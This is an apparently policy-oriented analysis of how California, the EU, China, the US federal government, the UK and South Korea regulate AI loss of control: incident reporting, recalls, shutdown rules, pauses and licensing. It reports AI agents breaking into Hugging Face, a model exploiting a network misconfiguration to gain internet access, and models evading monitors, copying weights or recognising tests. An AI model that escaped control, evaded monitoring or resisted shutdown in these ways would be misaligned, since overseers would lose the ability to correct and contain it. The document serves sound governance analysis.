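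On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for AI companies to be required to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

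That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not a model that disabled its monitor or copied itself within its developer's network, because no third party would be involved. Such events may be the earliest signs of a serious loss of control, and outsiders have almost no chance of noticing them without a report.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other changes, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as Kuang reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The agencies' 85-page response, published two months later, recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting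 even stronger* (2026).

Legislation has been slower. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would soon issue another order so that agencies could prepare to carry them out. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026). Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 on 7 December, the first day of the new session. The bill would make loss-of-control incidents reportable and lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, as Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports. The legislature cannot advance the bill until January, so SB 53's 2025 definition of a critical safety incident still applies.

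The new threshold would not by itself have brought the Hugging Face attack into the category for catastrophic harm, since the agents hurt nobody. It could have helped through the deception category, because it is much easier to show that an incident materially increased the risk of one serious injury than of more than 50. A separate category for loss of control would be simpler, because officials would not have to prove deception or estimate a risk.

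### How wide the trigger should be

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the current laws require a developer to know whether a model was deceptive and how much more dangerous it is before it has to report, when reports are supposed to help officials find that out. The categories that require harm have a different weakness, which is that they cover events the government would hear about without a report, such as a model causing a disaster that killed 51 people.

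LawAI has proposed amendments to SB 53 based on events that a developer can observe. They would make the following reportable, whether or not anyone suffers harm:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of an unreleased model's weights;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously;
- damage to or disruption of critical infrastructure.

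The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below 10²⁶ FLOP and those still in training. The emergency office could add categories by regulation as models change.

LawAI also wants developers to report near misses. For example, a model might try to copy its weights to an outside server and fail only because an engineer happened to be watching. The attempt does no harm, but the next one might come when nobody is watching. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so officials could learn from them before people are hurt.

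The obvious cost is the number of reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and get around some control in one of every 10,000. Most cases are trivial, such as opening a folder that the agent had no permission to read. If the company reported every one, the state would receive:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year

If one report in 1,000 described something dangerous, officials would have to find about 37 such reports among 36,500 from a single company, and they might easily miss one.

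The number of reports could be far lower under a sensible definition. An agency could easily have read a report on each of the 80 or so losses of control that California alleges in its complaint against OpenAI, and it would probably have noticed a pattern well before the agents reached Hugging Face. The burden of a wider trigger therefore depends on how the law distinguishes a circumvented control from an ordinary mistake. LawAI's second category, read literally, could include a great many mistakes.

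The law can also treat incidents differently by urgency. Arnold and Llerena suggest quick reports for the few that need an immediate response and periodic reports for most of the rest. A developer in an emergency could send a brief notice and explain later, so its engineers can concentrate on stopping the damage. Companies could also combine and anonymise reports of minor events. Under this approach, a developer would promptly report the model that tried to copy its weights and include the agent that opened the wrong folder in a quarterly total.

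A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer with good monitoring will find more incidents than a careless one, so its record will look worse. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. For the EU, it also suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation, where people who report incidents are protected from sanctions. The Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Full immunity would go too far if it also protected a company that had ignored repeated warnings, but a regulator could protect reporting and still punish the negligence behind the incident.

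LawAI's provision on near misses would let developers decide which incidents "in their opinion" matter to public safety. Developers would not have to guess what a court will think, but a company could leave out an embarrassing near miss and say it had not considered the incident important. The provision would be a useful addition to a list of observable events, but it could not replace one.

The case for a wider trigger is stronger than the case against it. Too many reports would waste officials' time, but officials can raise a threshold that turns out to be too low, whereas they may never learn what they missed if it is too high. The first step should be to require prompt reports when a model escapes its developer's controls or attacks someone else's systems, and periodic reports of near misses until officials know how many there are.

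Officials would also need the power to follow up on reports. SB 53 does not authorise the emergency office to demand a technical investigation or even a second report. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with the help of outside experts, and warn other developers that might have the same weakness. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years.

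## Powers to withhold or shut down a model

The European Commission can keep a dangerous model off the EU market or have it removed, and Chinese regulators can suspend a public AI service. The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on penalties instead, although legislators in California and New York first proposed stronger measures. It is unclear how far any of these powers covers a model that a company is still testing, and the break-ins of 2026 began during such testing.

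### The European power to restrict, withdraw or recall

The official text of the European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may request from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- compliance with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documentation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
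- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Withdrawal stops further supply of the model, while a recall also takes it away from existing customers, for instance by disabling their access. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with its request.

The first item in Article 93's list of measures in the EU AI Act does not cover Article 55, so the Commission has to evaluate a model before it can demand better safeguards against loss of control. Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, even though that is the most drastic measure. The Commission would still have to explain why a milder measure would not work, under EU law's general principle of proportionality.

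Suppose customers complain that Tern, the hypothetical model in the section on the EU, keeps working after they cancel its tasks. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents and test results.
2. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission evaluates Tern or appoints independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the model's weights and the same access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run.
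3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the company offers to stop Tern from working unattended for more than an hour, the Commission can make that commitment binding.
4. If the company offers nothing adequate, the Commission requests safeguards, a restriction or a recall. Providers have the procedural rights in the EU's product surveillance law, as a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before officials act.
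5. If the company refuses, the Commission can start proceedings for a fine. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

All this could take months. In an emergency, the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must make an initial finding that the company has broken the AI Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to block a release in advance. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the provisions of the Act that the regulation relies on authorise detailed rules for evaluations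 and fines but do not mention interim orders.

The Commission has not publicly used any of these powers against a frontier developer. Its spokesman raised the possibility of a recall on 11 September, which according to Cornelißen was the first time the Commission had done so publicly in connection with particular incidents. By early December, however, it had only requested information, Stanciuc reports.

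Experts also disagree about whether Article 93 covers models in testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. The wording of Article 93 suggests a compromise, since a company cannot withdraw a model it has never offered but can still add safeguards to it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that these safeguards might include cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problems.

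Even a recall would do little about a model that was already out of control. Article 93 governs the EU market, so a recalled model could keep running in a data centre in Texas. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could retrieve every copy. Pandit adds that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved on to another, which leaves it unclear how regulators could prevent the next incident.

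### What Chinese authorities can suspend

Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service under the 2023 Interim Measures if its provider commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a violation. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked in China. Like the rest of the Measures, these powers do not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A company whose service is suspended does not have to delete the model or stop running it.

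An ethics review can stop internal work, but only if somebody recognises an ethical violation. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, authorities can also restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major public security emergency, if the State Council approves. They could use this power to isolate a data centre from which a model was attacking other systems, even if the model had no customers. But this would also cut off everyone else in the area, and it wouldn't contain a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. The circuit breakers in China's AI Safety Governance Framework would be more precise, but companies don't have to install them.

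### The shutdown rule and release ban that the states dropped

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to build an off switch before they started training any model that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version under their control. They also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar switch for their customers' work. This second switch would have been valuable because a model that had disabled its developer's shutdown script might still have been unable to interfere with the cluster operator's.

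The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His first objection is a fair criticism of thresholds, but SB 53, which he signed a year later without a shutdown rule, uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

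An off switch alone would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could presumably stop its own agents, but it first had to notice what they were doing, so a shutdown rule also needs a monitoring rule.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could have asked a court to block a release. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, and the final law of March 2026 focuses on plans, disclosure and incident reports.

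The difference matters when a company follows a bad plan. If a model evades its monitor in 30 of 100 tests and the company's framework allows up to 40, the final law lets the company release the model as long as it describes the results honestly. Under the original version, a court could have found the risk unreasonable anyway. Developers could reasonably object that they would not know in advance what a judge would consider unreasonable, although courts apply similar standards in negligence cases against manufacturers, and companies in other dangerous industries have learned to work with them.

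The states can still ask a court for an order under older laws, but this is slow. California did so when it sued OpenAI in November, four months after the attack.

### The order that took two models offline

The only known case of a government forcing a leading model offline relied on export controls. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

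The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 arose from concern about misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials apparently knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic considered the method narrow and noted that other public models could find the same flaws. According to S&P Global, a Commerce official later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

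Lawyers disagree about whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether access to a model counts as an export. The department lifted the controls by letter on 30 June, after 18 days. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for imposing them again and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

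The episode shows that a government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of users within hours. But the order restricted who could use the models and did not forbid running them. Anthropic could apparently have kept using both internally with American staff, so a similar order would not have contained a model escaping from its developer.

### OpenAI's voluntary pauses

OpenAI has twice paused work that regulators had no clear power to stop. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. In September, an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, according to Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the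 company reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

No law is known to have required either pause. The pauses show that stopping is technically possible and that a leading company can tolerate it for a couple of weeks. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop and when the danger was over. A competitor in the same position could have carried on, and OpenAI might decide differently if a rival were about to overtake it. A state could partly enforce such a pause without a new law. If a company's published framework promised to halt training after any escape, SB 53 would penalise it for continuing, although the company could remove the promise later.

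In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. A shared pause would remove some of the competitive pressure, but without a law, any company could drop out at any time.

### Reviewing models before they build their successors

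One current proposal would forbid a developer to use a new internal model to build the next one until the model had passed a review. The developer could still train and test the model, but could not let it write training code, produce training data or run experiments for its successor. The rule is meant to prevent a misaligned model from passing its goals on to later models before anyone noticed.

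Inspectors could look for breaches by checking records of who or what changed the training code and how the company used its computing power. A company might falsify these records, so outside evaluators would need to work inside it. Lorica notes that Anthropic already gives researchers from METR access similar to that of employees.

Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds this proposal practical in principle but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. A developer's own assessment may not be enough, and a government agency would struggle to hire enough people who understand the systems. The best answer is to divide the work. A public body could set the criteria and appoint outside testers to assess the model. In the United States, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would create a permanent AI Safety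 Board in the Commerce Department, which could take on this work, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Tests would still miss some dangerous models, but a review would at least force a company to examine its model before handing over its research.

Another version would require three to nine months of public use before a model could do internal research. Lorica doubts that this would reveal the relevant risks, which seems right, because members of the public never give a chatbot the chance to alter its successor's training data. The wait would also hold back research, since a company that finished a new model every three months and had to wait six would always do its research with a model two generations old.

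### Pausing recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI improves the process that produces better AI, so each advance can speed up the next. Suppose the first new generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Four generations would then take:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 11.25 months

Progress may not speed up this much, because experiments still need time and chips. But the example shows why some people want a pause before the process starts.

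The strongest objection is that nobody has a workable definition of what the pause would forbid. Lorica distinguishes a single, limited improvement from one that improves the process behind further improvements, and asks whether it would count if a coding agent improved a training pipeline, or ran experiments and selected the best results. A legislature could try several definitions:

| Possible definition | What a developer could not do | Main weakness |
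|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI in AI research | Let a model suggest a line of training code | Bans ordinary software tools |
| A complete research cycle without human approval | Let agents choose, run and adopt experiments by themselves | A person could approve everything unread |
| AI that speeds up research beyond a fixed rate | Continue once progress is, say, twice as fast as it would be without AI | Nobody can observe how fast it would have been |

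Defenders of a pause can reply that laws often regulate an imperfect but checkable substitute for the real concern, as speed limits do for dangerous driving. A rule could forbid any model to change a successor's training code, data or rewards unless a named employee had examined the change and could explain it. Inspectors could pick 50 changes at random and question the employees who approved them, and anyone who had approved thousands in a day would have trouble answering.

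That rule would slow the process and keep people involved, but would not stop it. A real pause would need the second definition, with strict requirements for human approval, and constant access to a company's internal records. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. This is more plausible for limits on computing power or network access than for limits on where research ideas come from.

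### Banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

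The obvious difficulty is that inspectors cannot test for superintelligence until someone has built it, and by then the ban has failed. An enforceable version would have to prohibit something measurable, most likely training above a certain amount of computation. Large training runs are hard to hide. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer achieves 40% of that in practice, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days requires:

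(3 × 10²⁶) ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 96,000 chips

A site with that many chips uses as much electricity as a small city. But a cautious government would set the limit well below today's frontier, since nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs. At a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 3,200 chips, which a company could much more easily hide among ordinary data centres.

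Critics argue that a country that imposed a ban alone would give the lead to its rivals, and perhaps to developers who take fewer precautions. Supporters accept that a ban has to be international, and point out that a system no government could control would harm all of them. Their point is a good argument for negotiating a ban, but it gives a single country little reason to adopt one before others agree.

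### Licensing

Under a licensing law, a company could not train or release a model above a set threshold without official permission. Speaking to the US Senate in 2023, Altman proposed a similar system, in which an agency could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI.

The main advantage of licensing is that the company would have to show that Tern was safe enough before selling it, rather than the Commission having to find fault with it. Uncertainty would then count against release. Breaches would also be easier to detect, because an inspector would first need to check only whether a licence existed. The law could require cloud companies to ask customers for a licence before renting them tens of thousands of chips. It would have to cover training and internal use as well, because a licence for release alone would miss the incidents of 2026.

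Opponents worry that officials would have great power and no reliable way to use it. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will stay under control, so an honest regulator might have to refuse every application. A weaker regulator might approve models because they passed tests, even if the models had recognised that they were being tested. Large companies could also afford the process more easily than new competitors. The June order against Anthropic gives some idea of how officials might act without clear rules.

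Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence need not require proof of safety. The law could list conditions that inspectors can check, such as an isolated training environment, a monitor that the model cannot alter and a shutdown switch in a separate system. It could also give a refused company the right to a hearing and an appeal. A high threshold for requiring a licence would exempt most new competitors. When Anthropic complied with the order, it made the related argument that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

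## Other national choices: the US federal government, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to guard against losing control of a model. In 2024 the British government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it has not passed one. South Korea and Japan have AI statutes, but South Korea's fines are small and Japan's law has no penalties for companies. All four governments want their AI industries to grow and have argued that heavy rules would hinder that growth.

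### The federal campaign against state laws

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. This normally requires a statute or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to issue it. President Trump's administration wants to pre-empt state AI laws but has no statute that does so. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

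On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law, so developers covered by California's SB 53 must still comply with it.

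The administration has kept trying to override state AI laws. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

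Federal pressure can still affect states. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled.

The administration's main argument is that a patchwork of state laws slows American companies in their race with China. That argument is reasonable for laws that differ widely, but weaker for the three state laws on frontier models, which share their core duties but differ on independent audits and deadlines for reporting incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. It notes that the strictest state bills failed, while those closer to what companies already did became law.

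### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would make federal testing compulsory. The Department of Energy would run the programme and could ask developers for code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. Developers that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day, BillTrack50 reports.

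The US Senate bill S. 2938 addresses loss of control more directly than most legislation. Its definition of the term, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that subverts oversight or shutdown, changes its safety constraints without authorisation, or pursues goals its designers did not intend. The definition also includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which arguably covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The bill treats "scheming behavior", such as hiding abilities from human operators, as a separate category, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

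This wide definition does less harm here than it would in a law that punished every loss of control, because the bill mainly uses the term to tell the department what to study. The programme would estimate how likely such incidents are, and the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

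The sponsors respond to the evidence dilemma by collecting evidence first, but they would require companies to supply it. The bill was still in committee in June 2026. A broad AI bill drafted by Sen. Blackburn's office also includes a title that would create an evaluation programme with mandatory participation.

### The FRONTIER Act

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to trade federal safety duties for limits on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their first draft, in June 2026, would have pre-empted state laws for three years. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the pre-emption, ArcaMax reports. Another critic said the draft would replace the minimum protections that states now set with a federal maximum.

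The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, including a model that evades its developer's control. The bill goes beyond state law in several ways:

- **Minimum content for safety frameworks.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set it by regulation. State laws let companies write frameworks that are almost impossible to break.
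- **Wider incident reports.** Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, without the states' condition that somebody must die or be injured.
- **Outside assessors.** The largest developers would undergo continuing assessment by organisations that the under secretary licenses, which would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient auditor.
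- **Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

The emergency power would fill the largest gap in current law, because it covers development. If the Secretary had known about the agents escaping from OpenAI's tests and judged the danger imminent and catastrophic, an order could have stopped the work before any release. PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for defying an order at up to $10 million per violation per day. A company that ignored one for 30 days could owe:

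30 × $10 million = $300 million

A wilful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

In exchange, states could not impose new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. The sponsors want a uniform standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Those three subjects make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require, so the clause's wording matters a great deal.

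In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would keep state laws in force where they are more protective than the federal law. Illinois could then keep its audits for any developer the federal audit rule did not cover. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If a state required faster incident reports and the federal law required fuller ones, a company could go to court over which was stricter.

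Neither bill is binding yet. Either bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before ending in early January, and would then have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

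### Federal testing, and whether it is voluntary

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release. No statute requires these companies to take part.

The administration came close to asking for more after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a process in which models would be released once "they've been proven safe". In late May, the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against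 the order overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 days in the May draft. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or advance clearance.

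Hacking ability is relevant to loss of control because a model needs it to break out of a well-secured environment. But the benchmark measures only what a model can do, so a model that always obeys its developer would score the same as an equally skilled one that looks for ways to escape. The government could use its testing agreements to find out whether a model tries to escape, but the order does not require anyone to check.

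Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had the opposite worry and called its voluntary nature a "fiction". Thierer's view gained some support ten days after the order, with the export control letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline. According to S&P Global, a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter before it went out.

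On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a general release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. A company that has seen a competitor lose its products overnight will find it hard to refuse a government request. The administration reportedly completed its framework for covered models in August but did not publish it.

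The think tank is right that the pressure was real, though OpenAI's delay is a single case and the company says it agreed to the delay. The framework still differs from a binding rule in ways that matter for safety. Developers cannot look up the standard, courts cannot easily review it, and officials can apply it to one company and spare another. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

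### The accord, the Super Intelligence Force and Trump's statements

After the summer's break-ins, the White House turned to self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

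Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the new term has the old legal definition, so a federal document on "Super Intelligence" may be about an ordinary chatbot.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and contacts with companies and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. One of the force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can already act against companies that deceive consumers, but the announcement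 did not extend that authority.

Trump's statements have shifted. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg quoted him as telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The last two remarks are compatible if by "guardrails" he meant promises like those in the accord, but none of the three places a duty on developers.

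| Federal measure | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | No. It directs federal officials, and state laws still apply |
| Testing agreements with five developers | No statute requires them to take part |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | No. Taking part is voluntary |
| Export control letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | It did, for one company and 18 days |
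| White House accord, September 2026 | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No. It has no announced powers over companies |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill and FRONTIER Act | Only if Congress passes them |

### The United Kingdom's missing bill

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the world's first state institute for testing frontier models, but its government at the time decided against a new law. A white paper that year gave existing regulators five principles, including safety and accountability, to apply in their own fields. Ministers argued that regulators who already knew medicine or finance would judge AI in those fields better than a new body could, and that guidance is easier to update than a statute.

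Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the bill would turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of the ministry. The government then delayed the bill, and in 2025 Kyle began to plan a broader one that would also cover copyright. Ministers were wary of discouraging investment and of moving too far from Washington's approach. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares countries as of 15 August 2026, still describes the UK as relying on its existing regulators.

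The AI Security Institute, as the testing body has been called since February 2025, therefore depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. It can test the models that companies choose to share, report weaknesses to them, publish research and advise ministers. Its researchers study whether models can copy themselves or evade monitoring, so it has more expertise on loss of control than most regulators. But it cannot demand access to a model, make a developer fix a problem or delay a release. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute in 2025 only after releasing it.

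Defenders of this arrangement say companies are more open with researchers who cannot fine them. This is plausible and may explain how the institute has gained access to so many models. But a company is most tempted to withhold a model when it expects bad results or is rushing to launch, which is when testing would be most useful.

Existing regulators are also poorly suited to this risk. A medical regulator can assess an AI system that reads scans, but no British regulator is responsible for frontier AI laboratories. Criminal law has a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act punishes people who knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, but if an AI agent breaks into another company's system without instructions, there may be no person who committed the offence. Campaigners want Parliament to establish the institute in law, with compulsory testing before release and a power to delay or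 block unsafe models.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone further than the other three. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines support for the industry with legal duties. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that the government set by decree and that matches the one in the American state laws. The decree also sets conditions about how advanced the system is and how much harm it could do.

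The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Neither duty mentions loss of control. The subject would be hard to leave out of an honest assessment after the events of 2026, but the article does not require the operator to test whether a model resists shutdown. A European developer that signed the Code of Practice would have to run that test.

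A separate part of the act covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Operators of these systems must provide for human supervision, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. This requirement addresses passive loss of control more directly than Article 32 does.

The penalties are weak. If a company neglects Article 32, the ministry first investigates and orders it to stop or correct the breach, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in roughly every half a minute. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so fines are unlikely to begin before January 2027.

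When the act took effect, officials acknowledged that no existing model met the conditions of Article 32. The largest models of 2026 probably pass the computation test but would still have to meet the other conditions. The act applies to foreign companies whose services affect Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in South Korea. But it defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it, so it seems not to cover a model that a laboratory keeps to itself.

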